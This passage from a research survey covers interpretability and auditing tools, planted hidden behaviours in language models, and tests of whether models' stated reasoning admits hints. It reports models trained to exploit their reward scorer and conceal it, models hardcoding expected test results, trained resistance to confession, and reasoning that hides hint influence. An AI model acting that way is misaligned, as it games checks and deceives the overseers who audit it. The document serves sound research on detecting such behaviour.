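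4. Have a judge check how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and discard weak investigations.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining computer code that included this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random number × max) + min

The random number is at least 0 and less than 1. For randomNum(10, 2), multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 makes the range 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

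Further edits supported the idea that the names had misled Gemma. It was wrong about 57% of the time with the names "upper" and "lower", and about 20% with "range" and "offset". Removing the surrounding code did not help. Even adding a comment to explain the actual roles of the two numbers lowered the error rate only to 73%.

Karvonen and colleagues take the correct answers from the results of the experiments rather than from Opus's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item describes a behaviour and an edit, with the claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out items with changes in between, because a rate measured from 30 responses is often off by 9 points or so, and noise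 could otherwise decide the label.

The false claims are not easy to spot, because they come from edits that Opus had selected for testing. The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that they could not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

### Three tools that did not help

The researchers then tested whether tools for reading activations help an observer judge these claims. The observer was a language model that saw the transcript and could use a tool up to five times. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives each observer's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

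| Observer | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the observers, and two of them made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result for Qwen3-8B. The result also held when they allowed more tool calls and when they restored the claims they had filtered out. They also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on improving the prompts and settings, but this didn't help.

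The tools did affect the observers' answers. The natural language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one case, a user asked about the goals of people who stream video games, and Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc" whom the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. From the transcript alone, the observer gave a probability of 0.56 that changing the default would matter, which was on the right side of 0.5. But the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so the observer inferred that Gemma had generated the name itself and lowered its estimate to 0.32.

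The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the researchers would edit and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Karvonen and colleagues searched the descriptions the observer had requested and found an explicit statement that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims. Hints of a causal link were more common, but they added almost nothing to what the observer could infer from the transcript.

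The researchers acknowledge several limits:

- The observers could only read activations. Letting them change the prompt would have amounted to running the experiment, and changing the activations would have come close.
- All three tools read activations, so the result does not cover methods that trace circuits or study the network's weights.
- Some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows the highest achievable score.
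- Every behaviour in the test has a cause that an edited prompt can reveal. People most want these tools for cases where no such experiment exists, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a model's answer.

The result therefore suggests caution about those harder cases but isn't direct evidence about them. In earlier work, by contrast, the same kinds of tools helped uncover behaviour that researchers had planted in a model. Planted behaviour can leave unusual content in the activations, whereas the cause of a natural mistake is usually visible in the prompt. A tool can describe an activation correctly and still not improve an observer's predictions if the observer already has that information.

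Tools for reading activations could be defended as a way to suggest explanations rather than choose between them. To test this defence, Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours that natural language autoencoders had helped to explain, including the planned rhyme with "rabbit", described each one to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This weakens the case that the tool was needed, although the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers and may have made the causes easier to guess. The test also doesn't cover other uses, such as scanning thousands of transcripts for something odd.

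### Self-explanations of unexpected behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also gave observers the models' own explanations of their unexpected behaviour, but these did not improve the observers' predictions. This differs from Mayne's result, possibly because the tasks were different. A model that bases a diagnosis on a patient's age can mention age in its explanation, but one that misreads a function because of the names "max" and "min" may not detect the mistake.

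A model's written reasoning can also miss the cause of its answer. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14, it included *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning referred to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. Moving it to the end reduced the count to 4 out of 30, which suggests that popularity was not the main reason for the choice.

After training on CHIVE's written explanations, models produced explanations that helped weak observers but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently gave specific causes that were often wrong. Testing only weak observers would have made the training look successful.

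Training models to judge the yes-or-no claims worked much better. Qwen3-8B and a far larger Qwen model both became about as good as Opus 4.8 at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour. However, Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well after training on the same data. Qwen3-8B had therefore learned how it tends to behave, but there was no sign that it used private knowledge of its own workings. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models explaining themselves, but they tested models without this training and on much simpler decisions, so both results may be right.

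## Whether an explanation reveals a known bias

CHIVE needs experiments to find out why a model made an unplanned mistake. Researchers can avoid these experiments by creating the cause themselves. They can then run the bias-detection test that Gilpin and colleagues proposed, in which an explanation has to distinguish a network that relies on a cue from one that ignores it. For the cardinal classifier, the cue could be a bird feeder that appears in every training photograph of a cardinal and in no other training photographs.

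The test needs both a network that relies on the feeder to identify cardinals and one that does not, because an explanation that attributes the prediction to the feeder in both networks, or in neither, fails to distinguish them. The researcher also has to confirm the reliance without using the explanation, since a network may learn to recognise the bird even if every cardinal photograph in its training data includes a feeder.

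Gilpin and colleagues did not recommend this test for explanations of processing, but others have used it on salience maps.

### Captions in photographs

Kim and colleagues used the test to check concept activation vectors, which are directions found from examples of a concept. They collected photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each picture. They trained four networks, each on a version of the dataset with a different amount of caption noise. At 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the right caption.

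Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed what it had learned. All four networks still recognised cabs well, so they had learned what cabs look like. Networks trained on noisier captions recognised cucumbers more accurately. The concept scores followed the same pattern. The score for the image was high for cabs in every network, and for cucumbers it rose with the noise.

Gilpin and colleagues describe the result in terms of how strongly the networks activate the caption vectors. But Kim's scores measure a concept's effect on the output, and a network can represent a caption without the caption affecting its output.

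Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could get the same information from salience maps. They showed 50 online workers maps from two of the networks, made with integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, and asked them to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. Whenever one type of map led them to the right answer, the other type did not.

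Accuracy on photographs without captions is an imperfect check of whether a network relies on captions, and Kim and colleagues call it only an approximation of the truth. A network might use the caption whenever there is one and the picture only when there isn't, and it would still do well on this check. Writing "cucumber" on a photograph of a cab would be a better test, because the caption and the picture would point to different answers.

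### Cues that users do not suspect

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether salience maps expose bad training data. They pasted every bird in a dataset onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures was 97% accurate at telling skies from bamboo forests with no animals in them, which shows that it had learned to use the backgrounds.

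They compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that highlights only the background, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08, although they had done best in Hooker's remove-and-retrain tests. They also used a more lenient ideal, which weights the background by the map the method produces when shown that background without the animal. All the methods then scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. This second comparison is partly circular, because each method's own output helps define the ideal it is compared with.

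Maps that highlight the background may not stop people from recommending a classifier. The researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier, and to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend it. For a classifier that relied on backgrounds, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, depending on the type of map. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the classifier anyway. Participants rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

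A follow-up made the test harder by using cues that users might not think of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, worked with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they calculated

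spurious score = share of other images that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added

If adding the tag to 200 X-rays of older children makes the network label 180 of them "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. A network counted as reliant if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue. Unlike accuracy without captions, this score measures whether the cue can override the rest of the picture.

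The table shows how closely maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A good method would score high for the network that relies on the tag and low for the one that ignores it.

| Method | Hand X-rays, relies on tag | Hand X-rays, ignores tag | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
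| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps barely distinguished the two networks, and plain gradients matched the ideal map better for the network that ignored the tag. Someone who looked only at the network that relied on the tag would have concluded that the maps worked. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

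To imitate a user who does not suspect the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on images without it. They conclude that the maps would not warn such a user. The results for guided backpropagation support this, since its maps for the two networks had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75. For the other methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. But a difference between maps would warn a user only if they had a normal network for comparison and knew how much the maps of two normal networks would differ.

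Assuming that the user sees only images without the tag is also harsh. If a fifth of a hospital's X-rays carry the tag, someone who looks at 20 random maps has a 99% chance of seeing at least one tagged image. Their main difficulty would be deciding whether a highlighted tag shows that the network relies on it, since the maps often highlight the tag in networks that ignore it.

Concept activation vectors gave fewer false alarms, and they detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. They could not reveal a concept that nobody had thought to test. A study with 200 people found the same limitation. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, and the researchers told only some of them which cues to look for. The table gives the median ratings.

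| Explanation shown | Normal classifier, not told of cues | Normal classifier, told | Biased classifier, not told | Biased classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had concept scores and knew about the cues rejected the biased classifier. Among those who did not know, SmoothGrad and concept scores lowered the biased classifier's rating from 4 to 3 but did not affect the normal classifier's, so the explanations seem to have raised some doubt. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from biased and unbiased networks, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some methods can detect cues nobody suspects.

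### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a whole pattern of behaviour in a language model and ask investigators to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams they challenged found the hidden objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successful techniques included inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder.

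Four teams and one model are too few for comparing tools, and people who know the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used a language model as the investigator and built 56 models for it to audit. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They created four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of discouraging confession:

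- To plant the behaviour, they trained the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it.
- To discourage confession, they trained the model either to imitate unrevealing answers or with a method that also penalised revealing ones.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a judge counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the audit 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The table gives some of the average success rates.

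| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply whose opening is supplied, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

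The three best tools obtain text that the model would not write in an ordinary chat, without looking inside the model. For example, a model that favoured Anthropic's researchers tended to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test. Without the helper model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. For models given the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

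The investigator can also fail to use good evidence from a tool. In models that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, which the investigator then pursued. A more capable investigator might use more of the evidence, so the ranking of tools could change as models improve.

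AuditBench does not test whether a tool avoids false alarms, which is half of the test that Gilpin's group described. Every model has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses are not penalised, so a tool that led the investigator to suspect every model of flattery would succeed on the ones that do flatter. Adding models with no planted behaviour and counting how often the investigator reports one in them would measure false alarms.

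### Doubts about planted behaviour

Researchers who plant a behaviour know what to look for, but planting can also make the behaviour unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues studied 33 models trained on narrow topics. They subtracted each original model's activations from the trained model's on the same unrelated text. The differences revealed the topic of the training, and an automated investigator that used them did much better than one that could only chat with the models. A behaviour that emerged from ordinary training on varied data would probably leave a weaker and more scattered trace. Karvonen and colleagues, whose CHIVE cases arose without planting, consider it unclear whether a tool's success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

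Szablewski and colleagues tested how much it matters how a behaviour is planted. They trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to mention submarines in military discussions. They planted each behaviour in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They also trained other models to imitate these models' outputs. Activation oracles, the models that answer questions about activations, identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the imitators. The figure was 10.8% when the researchers had built the behaviour into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a natural bias might arise.

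No training method made detection easiest for every behaviour, tool and base model. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in unrelated data to make the test more realistic. But in eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the behaviour substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones. The study is still strong evidence against ranking tools on models all trained by the same method.

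Planting a behaviour in a model can also cause damage that hides the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to decide whether to buy a car using a secret rule. Because the training had taught them to answer only "yes" or "no", some no longer gave reasons when asked. An investigator would struggle to learn anything from talking to such a model, so tools that read activations would have an unfair advantage.

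Wang and colleagues then used several training methods to give the general-purpose model Llama 3.1 8B one of three biases when answering medical questions. The biases favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, and low doses for Asian patients. They audited 163 versions that showed a bias often enough. Tools that read or changed activations helped to find the racial bias, but honesty steering made the age bias harder to find. Damage from training also affected the results, though not always in the same direction. Versions with the racial bias revealed more about it in their activations if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while versions with the gender bias revealed less if they had stayed better at general conversation.

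Wang and colleagues advise against mixing general chat data into the training data. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the model's reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's, for instance by adding bullet points. Their models' activations barely revealed the topic of the training even without mixing, so mixing could do little to hide it. The advice may not apply to models whose activations do reveal the topic.

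When an auditor could only talk to these models, its success depended heavily on whether they mentioned the bias in their reasoning (correlation 0.79). Wang and colleagues had trained the models only on answers, so they were not trained to reveal or conceal the bias in their reasoning.

### Hints and stated reasoning

Researchers can test a model's stated reasoning without retraining the model, by planting the bias in the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits this approach to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models example questions whose right answers followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention why. A typical version of the test now works as follows:

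1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave models six types of hint, including a professor's opinion, information hidden in the question's metadata and clues in the code that would grade the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

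Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions, using the same six types of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) compared two more models on difficult science questions.

| Study | Model | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
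| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |
| Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 54.3% |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 89.4% |

Newer results show that low rates of acknowledging hints are not inevitable. Young found that a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. But comparisons between studies are rough, because the rates depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In an earlier analysis of the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three automatic methods of judging this gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

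The measured rate of acknowledgment also depends on where researchers look for it. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that a final answer is a summary that omits most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

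### What silence about a hint shows

If a hint changed the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, a reader would wrongly expect the same answer without the hint. In that sense the explanation has failed, whatever the reason for the omission.

The stated reasons may still be true. Suppose a model is undecided between B and D, and the professor's remark leads it to examine D first. It finds a good argument for D and stops. That argument produced the answer, even though the model might have chosen B without the remark. Alternatively, the model might settle on D because of the remark and then invent an argument for it. Both cases count equally against the model in the hint test. To tell them apart, a researcher could change a step in the argument and see whether the answer changes.

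A model's failure to mention a simple hint is also weak evidence that it could hide a complicated plan. A model can follow a hint without written reasoning, but it may need written reasoning to complete a task with many steps. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning can be very useful for monitoring a model even if it does not fully reflect the model's computation. Chen's more worrying finding is that models rewarded for exploiting hints during reinforcement learning learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

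Whether a model reports a hint may depend on the kind of hint. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints for 445 logic puzzles. According to Young, the model reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because harmful hints conflict with the model's own working, while helpful ones agree with it. An average rate across both kinds would hide this difference.

An explanation that mentions a hint is not necessarily faithful. Suppose a hint changes 30 out of 100 answers for each of two models. The first model mentions the hint in 24 of those 30 cases and never in the other 70, while the second mentions it in all 100. The usual test counts mentions only in the cases where the answer changed, so the first model scores 80% and the second scores 100%. But the second model's reasoning gives no indication of when the hint mattered, whereas the first model mentions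 the hint only when it changed the answer. Researchers could detect this difference by also counting mentions in the cases where the hint had no effect.

### Measures that need no hint

Hint tests cover only the influences that a researcher thinks to plant. Jia and colleagues instead try to measure whether the information that determines an answer passes through the written reasoning. They call the prompt *P*, the reasoning *C* and the answer *A*, and look for three properties:

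- Sufficiency means that the reasoning determines the answer. They give the reasoning to another model and measure its uncertainty about the answer, *H*(*A* | *C*), which should be low.
- Completeness means that the prompt adds nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known. (This is a fifth meaning of the word.) In symbols, the mutual information *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) should be close to 0.
- Necessity means that changing the reasoning would change the answer.

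One way to measure completeness is to stop the answer from attending to the prompt and see how much the probabilities of the possible answers change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this change and is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives D a probability of 0.9 with direct access to the prompt but 0.1 without it. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76, so something in the prompt that favoured D did not pass through the reasoning. To measure necessity, the researchers block access to the reasoning instead, and a large change means that the answer depends on the reasoning.

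This does not fully isolate the effect of the written words, because the model computed its activations for the reasoning while it could still attend to the prompt. A hint could therefore influence the answer through those activations without appearing in the text.

Another measure uses gradients to calculate how sensitive the answer is to each token, then divides the total sensitivity into the prompt's share and the reasoning's share. Longer reasoning may lower the prompt's share because it has more tokens to add up. If 100 prompt tokens have a sensitivity of 2 each and 300 reasoning tokens have a sensitivity of 1 each, the prompt's share is 200/500, or 40%. With 900 reasoning tokens of the same sensitivity, the prompt's share falls to 18%, although the answer is just as sensitive to the prompt.

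Jia and colleagues checked their measures against the two models in the table, on questions where a hint had changed the answer. The uncertainty and gradient measures correctly ranked Qwen3-8B above the other model, since it acknowledged hints more often. The divergence measure of necessity ranked them the other way round. This is useful evidence against the divergence measure but only weak support for the others, since any measure has an even chance of ranking two models correctly by luck. The two gradient shares are also closely related, because when one rises the other usually falls.

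An older way to test necessity is to delete part of the reasoning or insert a mistake. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, object that this also changes the information available to the model, so the answer may change for that reason alone. They shuffle the steps instead and calculate

score = ln(probability of the answer with the steps in order) − average of ln(probability with the steps shuffled)

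For answers of several tokens, the score uses the average of the logarithms over the tokens. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 with the steps in order and 0.4 after every shuffle, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. A high score suggests that the answer depends on how the steps build on each other. But a model may also react to shuffled reasoning because it is unusual text, as image classifiers react to photographs with holes in them. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored the steps, because some reasoning works in any order. For example, three independent pieces of evidence for a diagnosis support it whichever comes first.

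Yu and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-4B using the score as a reward, alongside a reward for correct answers. They then tested the model with hints, which were not part of the reward. It acknowledged 34.0% of the hints that changed its answers, compared with 20.2% for the best other training method they tried. The improvement suggests that the score and hint tests measure related things, although the model still left out about two-thirds of the hints that changed its answers.
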